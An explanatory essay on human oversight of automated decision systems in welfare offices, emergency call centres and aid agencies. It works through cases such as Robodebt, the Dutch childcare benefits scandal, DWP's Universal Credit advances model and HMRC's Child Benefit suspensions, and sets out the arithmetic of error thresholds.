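# Human oversight of automated decisions in emergency response and social services

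## What these systems decide and where people come in

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person or gives an official a score or recommendation on which to base one. Welfare offices, child protection agencies, emergency call centres and relief organisations all use such systems. Some use artificial intelligence, while others use only a formula. Human oversight is the monitoring of a system by people who can detect its errors and prevent or correct their effects. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU's privacy authority for its own institutions, uses nearly the same definition in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) and warns that adding a person to a process does not in itself improve outcomes. A lot depends on when the person is involved and what they can do at that stage.

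### Five uses

The simplest use is working out whether someone qualifies for a benefit and how much they should get. Portugal's social security portal has calculators that apply the same legal formula as the administration, so people can check their entitlement in advance. *Social Protection Rights in the Age of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Frota, 2026) describes these calculators and a much worse case, Serbia's Social Card registry, which began in 2022 and excluded an estimated 22,000 to 27,000 people, a disproportionate number of them Roma or disabled.

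Fraud systems pick out claims for someone to check, without changing the entitlement rules. The Dutch SyRI system combined up to 17 government databases to score residents of low-income neighbourhoods for fraud risk, until a court ruled against it in 2020. Fraud systems can also end up accusing people. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (Dedyaev, 2026) recounts how Michigan's MiDAS, a system for detecting fraud in unemployment benefits, falsely accused tens of thousands of recipients.

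When someone reports suspected child abuse or neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool uses public records on the family to calculate a risk score. Hotline staff consider that score when they decide whether to send an investigator.

Emergency call centres use software to sort callers. In Lake County, Indiana, a voice assistant named AVA answered more than 35,000 non-emergency calls in six months, according to CBS News' *Indiana 911 call center turns to AI to take non-emergency calls*. Most centres start with non-emergency calls, but New Orleans began with 911 calls about motor accidents, according to its director in *Improving 9-1-1 Operations with Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a collection of case studies from NTIA, a US telecommunications agency.

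After a disaster, agencies must decide which places and households get help first. Damage models compare satellite images from before and after a storm or earthquake and grade the damage to buildings. Other models identify poor households. In Togo, researchers used mobile phone records to find people for emergency cash payments during the COVID-19 pandemic. Frota counts that work among the studies in which machine learning was more accurate than the older formulas.

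### Two ways to be wrong

Wrongful exclusion means refusing, stopping or delaying help for someone who is entitled to it or needs it. Delay counts because rent money that arrives after an eviction, even in full, is too late to prevent it. Wrongful inclusion means giving help to someone who does not meet the criteria. Both errors also occur in emergency call handling, where a caller with chest pains may wait behind a noise complaint, or an ambulance may go to someone who did not need one.

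Public accounts include versions of both. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays most British benefits. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) puts DWP's overpayments from fraud and error in 2025-26 at about £9.9 billion. DWP underpaid claimants by £1.2 billion through official mistakes. Claimants missed a further £3.7 billion through their own errors, which DWP publishes separately from its fraud and error statistics. These figures exclude people who qualified but never applied.

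### Fixed rules and learned models

A rule-based system applies conditions that people wrote beforehand, such as paying a set amount to anyone whose income is below a certain line. A learned system takes its pattern from past cases. Frota further divides learned systems by whether anyone can read the result. A proxy means test, which estimates a household's poverty from things like housing and family size, uses a statistical formula that an expert can inspect. A machine learning model stores its logic as numerical weights that no person chose and that are hard to put into words. A readable formula is still of little use to households that cannot see it, as in Colombia, which kept the income parameters of its Sisbén poverty index confidential.

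Automated systems can cause harm without machine learning, and Australia's Robodebt programme is the standard example. It compared tax office data with the income that benefit recipients had reported, spreading annual earnings evenly over the year. Suppose a worker earns A$26,000 in the first half of a year, loses the job, claims benefit for the second half and truthfully reports no income. The programme correctly divides the earnings by the year's 26 fortnights, but it then counts the resulting A$1,000 as income in every fortnight, including those on benefit, and calculates a debt that the worker does not owe.

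Rules also fail when the data is wrong. In Serbia, the registry treated a funeral donation as income and counted cars their owners had long since sold for scrap. A social worker on a home visit might have noticed these errors, but the new design reduced social workers' discretion to act on what they found. Dedyaev notes that a front-line official can soften a rule for one person, whereas softening a rule in a computer program means changing the program.

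Models trained on past cases score new ones by how closely they resemble those cases, so an honest claimant whose file looks like past fraud will get a high fraud score. If the past decisions were unfair, the model can reproduce that unfairness without anyone writing it into a rule.

### Who must act and who may

A decision is fully automated when the result takes effect without anyone acting on the individual case. With decision support, the system gives advice and a person formally decides. People often use the terms human "in the loop" and human "on the loop" loosely. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish the two by what happens if the person does nothing. With a human in the loop, no result takes effect unless that person acts. With a human on the loop, the result takes effect by default, but the person can stop or change it.

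Two benefits offices might use the same software differently. One sends a refusal letter only after a caseworker approves it, while the other sends the letter at five o'clock unless a caseworker vetoes it. If all the caseworkers are ill one day, the first office refuses nobody and the second refuses everybody on the list.

Baum and Laux count a person as "in the loop" if their sign-off is mandatory, however routine it has become, so the label doesn't guarantee careful review. The EDPS adds that if a reviewer accepts an output mainly because a computer produced it, the decision is effectively automated. The timing of a review also matters, because a weekly audit of past decisions can change how the system treats next week's claims but comes too late to stop the refusals it examines.

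Some of the people with the most influence over these systems never see an individual case. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (2024) distinguishes the official who makes the final decision from the politicians and regulators who set a system's longer-term goals. The European Commission's ethics guidelines use "human-in-command" for the related idea of control over whether and how to use a system.

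### One benefit claim

Universal Credit is the UK's main benefit for people of working age. New claimants who need money before their first payment can ask for an advance, and the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) paid 1.4 million of these in 2024-25. A machine learning model estimates the probability that a request is fraudulent. DWP describes the process in a transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*.

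The people who design the model influence how a claim is handled before anyone makes it. DWP's analysts trained the model on the characteristics of earlier claims and the outcomes of earlier advance requests, and somebody had to choose the score above which a request counts as high risk. If staff wrongly refused honest people in the past, the training data may include those refusals as examples of fraud.

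Claimants then enter most of the data. The National Audit Office notes that the system's complexity causes genuine mistakes by both claimants and officials. It also disputes who is responsible for some of these mistakes, because DWP has classed undeclared income from other benefits as claimant error even when DWP's own records contained that income.

The model then scores the request in real time. If the score is high, a DWP employee reviews the available information and approves or declines the request. The employee does not see the score or learn that a model made the referral, and DWP mixes in requests from a control group. This is a sensible way to keep reviewers from deferring to the model, but it also prevents them from finding out why a request scored high.

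DWP says that humans make all payment decisions, but in the same record it compares the waiting time for flagged requests with that for requests "approved automatically". Most likely, an employee is "in the loop", in Baum and Laux's terms, before any request flagged by the model is refused, while many low-scoring requests are approved without human review.

A claimant may get the advance promptly, get it late or be refused. Flagged requests that staff approved took a median of one day longer, but the median does not show how long the slowest took. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports that staff refused around 7,000 flagged requests over three years. A refused claimant can ask again, and the refusal does not settle the underlying claim. DWP says that the standard appeal route applies, with no separate process for the model. The reviewer does not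 know about the model's part in the case and so cannot mention it.

Audit is the last point at which people can act. In its fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), DWP found that the model flagged non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, although staff refused flagged requests from both groups at an equivalent rate. So a larger share of non-UK applicants went through a check that ended in approval. For some age groups, the model flagged more people and was right less often. DWP decided to retrain the model and keep it running in the meantime. One weakness of this audit is that it treats the reviewer's decision as correct, so a wrongful refusal counts as a success for the model.

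The Independent Monitoring Authority, which monitors the rights of EU citizens in the UK, discussed classified material with DWP. It concluded in *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) that neither nationality nor anything similar is a risk factor in the model. This is compatible with DWP's own finding, because a model can flag foreign nationals more often based on other details of their claims. Outsiders cannot check which details, because DWP withholds the model's design.

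### One emergency call

The traditional process for handling an American emergency call has barely changed since the 1980s, according to Ramos in *Governing AI in emergency communications*. A person answers, enters the information into a system, sets the priority and dispatches an officer. Newer software is mostly used before these steps, on calls to the non-emergency number.

Suppose a resident of Anoka County, Minnesota, sees smoke behind a neighbour's garage, assumes it is a bonfire and calls the ten-digit non-emergency line. CBS News' *Anoka County to start using AI dispatcher for non-emergency calls* describes how a voice assistant named Eric collects a name, a phone number and a general description while dispatchers watch. The assistant is supposed to forward real emergencies to a live dispatcher. That sorting is the most important decision here, and it happens before the caller has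 spoken to a person.

Still, people have already shaped how the assistant handles calls. In Sparks, Nevada, dispatchers helped the vendor write the transfer rules for a similar assistant, and the department tested the rules for four months, according to Police1's *How AI is helping a Nevada police department reduce non-emergency dispatch calls*. The assistant also depends on what callers tell it, and a caller who says "just some smoke" gives it poor information.

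A dispatcher on the loop watches the assistant and may step in if it misjudges the smoke. Callers can also seek a person themselves. WVTF's *Calling Norfolk police for something that's not an emergency?* (2026) reports that callers in Norfolk, Virginia, can ask to speak to an agent. San Diego County's system puts a caller in the queue for a dispatcher when it cannot classify the call, according to Figueroa (2026), in *Calif. sheriff's department to answer non-emergency calls with AI*. This helps with unclear calls, but not with a fire that the software has classified as a bonfire with high confidence.

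Once the call reaches a dispatcher, the older process resumes, and no engine leaves until a person sends it. Callers have almost no way to appeal an automated decision except to hang up and dial 911. Lake County has a staff member audit AVA's work, but an audit after the call can only help later callers.

### Why agencies adopt them

Staff shortages come up in nearly every account from the call centres. San Diego County had 17 openings among 115 dispatcher posts. Norfolk's police chief told the city council in August 2026 that the city's call centre was short 16 people out of 83. But the centre's manager describes staffing as stable and says the aim is to keep operators free for emergencies. Surges make the shortage worse. Anoka County's dispatchers had four structure fires and a grass fire in one day.

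Speed and cost are the other selling points. Average hold times for San Diego's non-emergency callers who reached a dispatcher fell from 211 seconds to 128, though that compares one Tuesday with the same day a year earlier. In April 2024, Monterey County's system resolved 2,920 of 9,635 calls without a call-taker, according to its director in the NTIA case studies. Anoka County pays $60,000 a year for its assistant. The county gets about 1,100 calls a day, two-thirds of them non-emergencies, so the assistant would cost roughly 22 cents a call if it took every non-emergency call. These figures measure work taken off dispatchers, but not whether callers got what they needed.

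Benefit agencies also have backlogs, and checking everyone is slow. DWP used to require every Universal Credit claimant to attend a face-to-face appointment before it paid an advance. It now says that the model finds fraud about three times as effectively as random selection, which lets staff check fewer people. Agencies also hope programs will be more consistent than caseworkers, who may interpret the same file differently. But an error in a program affects every file that meets the same condition, while a caseworker's misreading affects only one caseload.

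## Why mistakes weigh more when people depend on the help

Shops, banks and streaming services also run programs that repeat one error across thousands of customers. A customer who gets a bad film recommendation loses an evening at most. The argument from dependence is an attempt to explain why the same rate of error is worse in welfare and relief. It rests on five claims:

- Recipients cannot go elsewhere for the help.
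- Losing food, rent or rescue does harm that later repayment does not undo.
- The institution has a duty to help, so it wrongs the people it fails.
- One faulty rule repeats the same error across thousands of cases.
- The people harmed are often those least able to object.

If these claims are right, an agency needs stronger evidence before it lets a system refuse or stop help than a shop needs before it turns away a customer. The agency also needs a faster way to correct mistakes. But each claim has exceptions, and the whole argument faces the objection that human officials make mistakes too.

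### Nowhere else to go

A family that loses its state benefit can't apply for it elsewhere, whereas someone refused a credit card can try another bank. In Gaza, the World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food agency, had been reaching between 1.5 million and 1.8 million people a month since the ceasefire, according to Khaleej Times' *UN World Food Programme to end monthly aid for 500,000 in Gaza* (2026). In October 2026 it announced that it would end monthly help for 500,000 people because it lacked money, leaving 1.1 million recipients on reduced amounts. The people WFP drops can't switch to a competitor, and about 1.4 million people in Gaza still needed aid to survive.

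However, some people depend on help more than others. British parents can earn up to £60,000 before they have to repay any Child Benefit, and a missed payment may only annoy a household near that level. People can also depend on a private company, for instance if it is the only electricity supplier in a valley, so this claim applies to private bodies as well as public ones. It gives a reason to ask, before each refusal, what the person will live on if the refusal is wrong.

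### What back pay does not repair

Suppose two British families, each with two children, lose their Child Benefit by mistake for eight weeks. At 2026-27 rates of £27.05 a week for the first child and £17.90 for the second, each family goes without £359.60, and each later gets all of it back. The family with savings loses only a little interest on them. The other family fell behind on its rent and took out an expensive loan, and the repayment doesn't cover the loan interest or undo the trouble with its landlord. The accounts show both errors as fully corrected. A late ambulance can't be corrected even in this way, because there is no missed payment to return.

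Wrong payments can do lasting harm too. If an office overpays a claimant for years, she may end up with a debt she cannot repay. When a relief agency has a fixed stock of flour, a sack given to a well-fed household is one that a hungry household does not get. In a rich welfare state, the public budget can spread the cost of an overpayment over millions of taxpayers, while the harm of a wrongful refusal falls on one household in a single month. The difference shrinks when the budget is fixed, and in a place like Gaza it may disappear. The argument from dependence is therefore not enough on its own to set an error threshold.

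### Humanitarian principles and legal rights

Governments and aid agencies have accepted a duty to help, though not all the same duty, so failing to help can wrong the people who depend on them. A baker who runs out of bread disappoints his customers but does not wrong them, because he has accepted no such duty.

Aid organisations say they follow four humanitarian principles. These grew out of the Red Cross movement, and the UN General Assembly has endorsed them. *Humanity* means addressing suffering wherever it occurs, to protect life and health and ensure respect for human beings. *Impartiality* means giving aid according to need alone, starting with the most urgent cases and making no distinction by nationality, race, gender, religion, class or political opinion. *Neutrality* means taking no side in hostilities or in political, racial, religious or ideological disputes. *Independence*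 means keeping aid decisions separate from anyone else's political, economic or military aims.

An agency can breach impartiality without intending to. If it finds poor households through mobile phone records, it will overlook those that own no phone, however hungry they are.

A legal right to social security gives a person a stronger claim than impartial aid does. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a 1966 treaty, recognises this right for everyone, and national laws set the conditions and amounts. If an impartial aid agency has one food parcel for two equally hungry families, it may draw lots, and the family that loses has no complaint against it. But if both families meet the legal conditions for a benefit, the benefits office must pay both, and a family it leaves out can appeal.

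Philip Alston, then the UN Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights, built on this right in his 2019 report to the General Assembly on digital welfare states. He warned that governments were using digital systems to predict, watch, detect and punish, often with the real aim of saving money. He wanted them to ask instead how technology could raise poor people's standard of living.

A duty to pay benefits changes which excuses are acceptable when an office makes a mistake. If the office owes someone money, it cannot answer her by pointing out that it pays most people correctly. A critic can fairly reply that the office also has a duty to taxpayers to be careful with their money, and that the covenant only obliges states to realise the right step by step, as far as their resources allow. The duty to pay also doesn't determine how the office calculates the amount, so it may use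 a machine to do so.

### Consent when refusing means going hungry

Agencies often justify collecting personal data by saying that recipients agreed to it. Agreement matters morally when people understand what will happen to their data and can refuse without losing something they need to live. The preamble to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation reflects this by treating consent as an unsuitable basis for using personal data when the organization has much more power than the person, especially if the organization is a public authority.

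On 14 May 2026 intruders broke into the application through which people in Gaza register for WFP food and cash. Goldberg and Loy reported in *Data of 600000 Gaza households exposed in WFP cyber attack* that the breach exposed the names, identity numbers, phone numbers and locations of about 600,000 households, and called it possibly the largest known breach of aid recipients' data. The locations included neighbourhoods, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. More than 2 million people had given WFP their details through the application, according to ICTJ's *Data of 600,000 Gaza Households Exposed in WFP Cyber-Attack* (2026).

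WFP told recipients about the breach in a Telegram message on 31 May and confirmed it to the press on 2 June. According to Bir (2026), in *UN food agency data breach exposes 600,000 Gaza households*, an anonymous whistleblower claims that an independent expert had warned WFP's feedback service about weaknesses in the application two days before the break-in. Nobody has established who took the data or why. Experts fear that armed forces or intelligence services could use the data to locate people, according to taz's *Linke fordert Aufklärung*. If one side in the war did obtain the register, WFP's neutrality would suffer even though the agency had not taken sides.

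Everyone in the register had filled in a form, but 7amleh, a Palestinian digital rights group, disputes that this amounted to consent. In *تسريب بيانات 600 ألف مستفيد يثير مخاوف إنسانية وأمنية في غزة*, an article in the Gaza daily Felesteen, the group argues that people gave up their data under compulsion, to get food, and that the 17-day delay kept them from taking early precautions.

People in urgent need can arguably still give valid consent. A patient with a burst appendix validly consents to surgery even though she might die without it. If hungry people could not consent, agencies could hardly register anyone, and WFP credits its application with faster registration. But the patient accepts only the risks of a competent operation, so her consent does not excuse a surgeon who uses a dirty scalpel. A mother in Gaza can agree to let WFP use her phone number to tell her when to collect flour,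 but WFP still has a duty to keep her data secure, give timely warnings and store only the details that the delivery requires.

She also has little power to enforce them. UN agencies are generally immune from lawsuits in national courts. Germany is a major WFP donor with a seat on its board, but when Left party members of parliament asked the government about the breach, it replied that WFP was responsible for how it used its own technical systems, according to taz. A recipient who loses her ration in the October cuts does not get her data back.

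### Repeated errors and missing complaints

A program repeats its error in every file that fits the rule, as Robodebt's did, but this also makes the error easier to repair. Once someone finds the faulty rule, the office can pull every file it affected and correct them together, whereas nobody can search for all the claimants a tired official treated unfairly. Repeated errors are therefore most dangerous where nobody looks for them, and many offices rely on complaints to find them.

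Complaining takes time, confidence, a working phone and often good command of the official language. When an office stops someone's income, it takes away some of these just when she needs them. People who struggled to apply, as with South Africa's online-only relief grant, will struggle to object as well. There are many exceptions, and some recipients organise, find lawyers and bring down ministers. But they may be the least isolated of those harmed, so the number of complaints is a poor estimate of the number of mistakes.

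### Officials err too

Much of this argument applies equally to human caseworkers who use paper files. Officials misread forms, lose letters, hold prejudices and take weeks to decide. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, opens enquiries into Child Benefit claims that look wrong. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), only about half of the enquiries in HMRC's other Child Benefit checks uncovered fraud or error, and the rest troubled people who had done nothing wrong.

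Withholding a better system can also lead to deaths. Suppose a district has 1,000 starving households. Staff who register people by hand reach 700 of them in the first month, while a model that uses satellite images and phone records would reach 800. An agency that rejects the model on principle leaves 100 more households without food that month. The 200 households that the model would miss have a grievance, but so do the 300 that the staff miss. Anyone who treats people's dependence on aid as an argument only against software overlooks those 300.

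This objection rules out a general preference for human decisions, but an institution still needs to take extra care whichever method it chooses. The harm begins the day the money stops, so the office should check before it stops payment. Back pay does not cover the damage, so the office should also record how long it takes to correct each mistake. Many of the people it harms will not complain, so it has to look for its own mistakes.

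Anyone who objects that a system saves lives or makes fewer errors than officials also needs evidence for that claim. The evidence should compare how the office performs when its staff use the system with how the same office performed before. A vendor's remark that people are biased does not provide that comparison.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Working parents in the Netherlands can receive a benefit that covers much of the cost of childcare, and they pay the rest themselves. The tax administration pays the benefit in advance, based on what parents expect to earn and spend, and settles the account after the year ends. Parents depend on this money to pay for the childcare they need to keep their jobs.

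From 2013 the tax administration used a self-learning model to score applications for risk. The model treated lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of higher risk, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), and the official who reviewed a high-scoring application got no explanation of the score. The Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. Separately from the model, a fraud team investigated whole childminding agencies and treated the parents who used them as suspects.

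If a parent could not prove part of her costs, the tax administration reclaimed the benefit for the entire year. This step, which involved no prediction, ruined many families. For example, a mother who received €12,000 and failed to pay €300 of her own share would have had to repay the full €12,000, whereas a proportionate correction would have cost her a few hundred euros. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, accepted this all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019. Officials also classed many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which barred them from an ordinary payment plan. The tax administration could then recover the debt from their wages and other benefits.

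Some parents lost their childcare, then their jobs and then their homes, and many describe divorces and years of illness. Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, counted more than 1,600 children of affected parents whom the authorities had placed in care between 2015 and 2021. When it compared the affected families with similar ones, it did not find that the scandal had made child protection measures more common. Individual histories therefore give strong evidence that the debts broke up some families, but the evidence for such an effect on the average family is weak. The government resigned in January 2021 and offered recognised victims at least €30,000 each, though money cannot restore the years that some parents and children spent apart.

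The scandal supports nearly all of the argument from dependence, including the claim about objecting, since for years parents who went to court lost there too. It does not support the view that human judgement is the remedy, because neither the officials who handled cases after the risk scoring nor the judges who later heard them caught the error.

### The UK child benefit suspensions

The British case is milder, and auditors have measured it more closely. HMRC had trouble finding claimants who had moved abroad without telling it. In a 2024 pilot, it sent the details of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants to the Home Office, the interior ministry, which used airline data to pick out those who seemed to have been away for at least 12 weeks. HMRC then checked its payroll tax records and dropped 527 people who appeared to have jobs in the UK. It suspended payments to the remaining 3,656, of whom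 61 per cent turned out to be ineligible. The rate for HMRC's other checks was one in two, so it had good reason to use the data.

HMRC then moved the payroll check to the end of the process. The experienced staff it had planned to use were not available in time for the August 2025 rollout, and it judged the check too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them. The National Audit Office found that a workshop of operational, analytical and policy staff had made this decision in May without formally assessing the risk to claimants. The airline data now covered five years instead of one, which HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun. Claimants who had travelled to other European countries got a 14-page form with 73 questions.

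HMRC still suspended the benefit when it opened an enquiry. It says that staff made each suspension without automated decision-making, so this was decision support with a person in the loop. The staff relied on data with known gaps. The data included trips that people had booked and then cancelled, and missed the return journeys of people who flew out and came home by ferry, by train or across the Irish border. Of 826 claimants in Northern Ireland who faced an enquiry, 744 (90 per cent) were eligible. According to Dunton (2026), in *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error*, an HMRC official told MPs that the pilot had probably covered only about 140 cases there. That may have been too few to reveal the problem.

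Press reports put the number of entitled parents at 17,048 out of 23,794. HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks, gave MPs that number in January 2026 as the number of people whose payments had resumed. HMRC later found errors in how it had recorded cases, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026), which summarises HMRC's March letter to MPs. The latest official figures are in a letter of 2 September from Marks (2026) to Parliament's Treasury Committee, which oversees HMRC.

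| Position at | Eligible | Ineligible | Still open | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of December 2025, as first reported | 17,048 | 1,109 | 5,600 | Dunton |
| December 2025, as later revised | 12,800 | 1,000 | 10,000 | Marks |
| April 2026 | 14,156 | 9,010 | 628 | National Audit Office |
| 27 July 2026 | 14,400 | 9,300 | 100 | Marks |

So about 60 per cent of the people whose payments HMRC suspended were entitled to them, rather than 72 per cent. The National Audit Office's press release, *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud*, gives a much lower count of "over 8000" eligible claimants. It appears to leave out 5,327 people whom HMRC cleared through payroll records after stopping their payments.

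Neither figure in the latest count is exact. HMRC eventually let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, so some of the 14,400 may not have been entitled. But it also ended payments to people who never replied. Its count of ineligible claimants rose from 1,000 in December to 9,600 in February, then fell to 9,300 as some people got their cases reconsidered. Many who did not reply had presumably left the country, but others may have been ill, moved house or given up on the form.

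Child Benefit is a weak test of how much dependence matters, because many of these parents had wages. HMRC kept too little information to judge how much harm the delays caused. It backdated payments but could not tell the auditors how long reinstatement took on average. Its revised figures suggest that about 1,600 eligible claimants still lacked a correct decision at the end of December, two months after it stopped opening new enquiries.

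Because the same fault was repeated across many cases, mistakes built up quickly but were also quicker to fix. HMRC realised around the middle of October that it had to act, yet it opened 5,240 enquiries in the week of 20 October, more than in any other week. Once it restored the payroll check, it reinstated 5,327 payments by the middle of November, which would have taken much longer if each mistake had had its own cause.

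Claimants did object, and HMRC handled more than 22,500 calls from them. MPs and journalists also took up their cases. But formal complaints about Child Benefit claims did not rise, and HMRC cited the low level of complaints and compensation when auditors asked about claimants' experience. It offered compensation to people who could show financial loss or distress, and by April 2026 it had paid 51 claimants a total of £3,200, or about £63 each. They were roughly one in every 280 people whose benefit it had wrongly suspended.

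Since March 2026 HMRC has checked payroll records and given claimants at least a month to reply before suspending payments. By 27 July it had opened almost 4,100 enquiries under this process and closed about 650. In almost half of the closed cases, the claimant was ineligible. That share may rise, because ineligible cases took longer to settle in the first rollout. Asking first means paying an ineligible claimant with one child about £117 for an extra month, which HMRC can try to recover.

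## Missing people in need versus paying people who do not qualify

HMRC asks Child Benefit claimants before suspending their payments, accepting some extra payments to people who have left the country so that it stops fewer payments to people who have not. Every office that acts on a score makes a similar choice when it sets the cut-off, the score above which a claim gets different treatment. No model separates good claims from bad ones perfectly, so a lower cut-off catches more wrongful inclusion but causes more wrongful exclusion, and a higher one does the reverse. Statisticians can estimate how many errors of each kind a cut-off will produce, but they cannot work out from the data how many families it is acceptable to leave hungry to stop one false claim, so somebody has to judge that.

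### A rule for stopping payments

Let p be the probability that a payment is wrong, meaning that the person does not qualify for it. Let B be the benefit of stopping a wrong payment and H the harm of stopping a correct one. If an office stops many payments with the same p, it gains p × B on average and loses (1 − p) × H. Stopping them is worthwhile only if

pB > (1 − p)H

Adding pH to both sides gives p(H + B) > H, and therefore

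p > H/(H + B)

If H is nine times B, the threshold is 0.9. If 80 of 100 claims are wrong, an office that stops them all does 80B of good, but stopping the 20 valid claims does 20 × 9B, or 180B, of harm. The good and the harm are equal when 90 of the 100 claims are wrong, and stopping them all does more good than harm only when more than 90 are wrong. If H and B were equal, the threshold would be one half.

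An emergency call centre can use the same arithmetic to decide whether to move a call down the queue. If delaying help for a heart attack is 99 times as bad as rushing to a minor complaint, the centre should downgrade a call only when it is more than 99 per cent sure that the call is minor.

The rule can also be used in reverse, to infer from an office's decisions how it must have weighed harm against benefit. About 40 per cent of the people HMRC suspended in its first rollout were ineligible, so suspending all of them made sense only if a wrongful suspension did less than two-thirds as much harm as a correct one did good. HMRC had expected a higher share, because 61 per cent were ineligible in the pilot. At that rate, suspending everyone would have been justified even if the harm was up to about one and a half times the benefit. But B, the benefit of a correct suspension, was small, because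 suspending at once instead of asking first saved only about a month's Child Benefit.

The rule is difficult to apply in practice. It needs scores that are real probabilities, so that about 90 out of 100 payments with a score of 0.9 are wrong, but many scores only rank claims. H also varies between households. A single cut-off treats families with and without savings alike, though an office could require more certainty before it stops paying someone with no other income. B is hard to estimate if stopping some false claims also deters other people from making false claims.

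A lawyer could object that the calculation trades one person's legal entitlement against savings on other people. If 95 of 100 claims are false and H is nine times B, the rule allows the office to stop all 100, although the five genuine claimants have done nothing to lose their right to the money. The office still has to look at each case, even though every procedure makes some mistakes and a benefit that nobody could ever refuse would soon run out of money. The rule is more convincing as a minimum, under which an office never stops a payment below the threshold and still hears the claimant above it.

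### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a fairly good model's flags can fall far short of 0.9. Suppose an office pays 100,000 claims, of which 3 per cent are wrong. Its model flags 70 per cent of the wrong claims and 10 per cent of the correct ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 2,100 | 900 | 3,000 |
| Correct claims | 9,700 | 87,300 | 97,000 |
| All claims | 11,800 | 88,200 | 100,000 |

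Only 2,100 of the 11,800 flags, or about 18 per cent, are right. Correct claims are so much more common than wrong ones that the tenth of them the model flags far outnumber the 70 per cent of wrong claims it catches. Staff picking claims at random would find an error in 3 per cent of them, so a vendor could truthfully advertise the model as six times better than chance, even though more than four in five of the people it flags have done nothing wrong.

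Catching more of the wrong claims would do little to make the model's flags more accurate. If it flagged all 3,000 wrong claims and still flagged 9,700 correct ones, 24 per cent of its flags would be right. For 90 per cent to be right while it caught 2,100 wrong claims, it could flag only about 233 correct claims, or 0.24 per cent of them, compared with 10 per cent now.

The result also depends on what counts as wrong. DWP tested a random sample of Universal Credit claims for its 2024-25 statistics and found 24 per cent of them incorrect, counting any error of 10p or more, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025). If 24 per cent of the claims in the example were wrong, about 69 per cent of the same model's flags would be correct. An office can therefore make its model look far more accurate by counting trivial errors, even those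 too small to justify stopping a family's income.

### Checks, pauses and suspensions

An office's response to a flag matters as much as how often the flag is right. Suppose the office suspends all 11,800 flagged claims, and H is again nine times B. It gains 2,100B from the correct flags and loses 9,700 × 9B, or 87,300B, from the wrong ones, so the people it is meant to serve would be better off without the model.

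Now suppose the office keeps paying while someone checks each flagged claim. The check slightly inconveniences an honest claimant, a harm of, say, a tenth of B. Replacing H with 0.1B lowers the threshold from 0.9 to about 0.09. The share of flags that are correct, 18 per cent, is well above this, and the office gains 2,100B while honest claimants lose 970B in total. Staff costs reduce that gain, and the calculation assumes that reviewers judge every claim correctly, which they often do not.

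A check does little harm only if payments continue and the claimant has little to do. Ideally the office uses records it already has, as HMRC did with payroll data in its pilot, so that the families it clears never learn they were suspected. According to the barristers' magazine Counsel, DWP has a risk score for every Housing Benefit recipient and sends councils lists of claims to review. How much being listed affects a claimant may depend on whether the council keeps paying during the review.

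A pause, such as the wait for a caseworker to review a flagged Universal Credit advance, falls between a check and a suspension. People who ask for an advance need money soon, so a short pause may matter more to them than a longer one would to a Child Benefit claimant with a salary. A check can turn into a suspension if the office sets a deadline and treats a claimant's failure to reply as proof that the claim was wrong.

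### The Universal Credit advances model

The Department for Work and Pensions' *UC Advances Model* (2025), the fairness assessment for 2024-25, allows a rough estimate of how often the model's flags are right. Staff refused flagged requests 2.9 times as often as requests in a random sample. DWP estimated that fraud and error accounted for between nothing and £60 million of the £0.8 billion it paid in advances, or at most 7.5 per cent. If fraudulent requests are about as large as honest ones, no more than about 22 per cent of flags would be right. The true share could be higher if fraudsters ask for smaller sums, or much lower, since the estimate of fraud starts at zero.

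Refusing every flagged request would therefore be indefensible. The National Audit Office puts the model's saving over three years at £4.4 million, or about £630 for each of roughly 7,000 refusals. If B is £630 and p is 0.22, automatic refusal would be worthwhile only if leaving an honest applicant without money caused less than about £180 of harm. So the case for the model depends on the caseworkers who review its flags.

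DWP carried out an earlier fairness analysis in February 2024 and released a redacted version to the Public Law Project, a legal charity, under freedom of information rules. According to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*, DWP found statistically significant differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality, both in whom the model flagged and in what happened next. The redactions hid which age groups and nationalities fared worse, and whether the model flagged disabled people more or less often than others. DWP said it had no immediate concerns about unfair treatment, because a person always makes the decision.

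In the 2025 assessment, DWP published the direction and size of the differences. It compared each group with a larger one on how often the model flagged their requests and how often staff refused the flagged requests. A value of 1 means no difference.

| Group | Compared with | Flagged | Flags that staff upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
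| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People who reported an illness | People who reported none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

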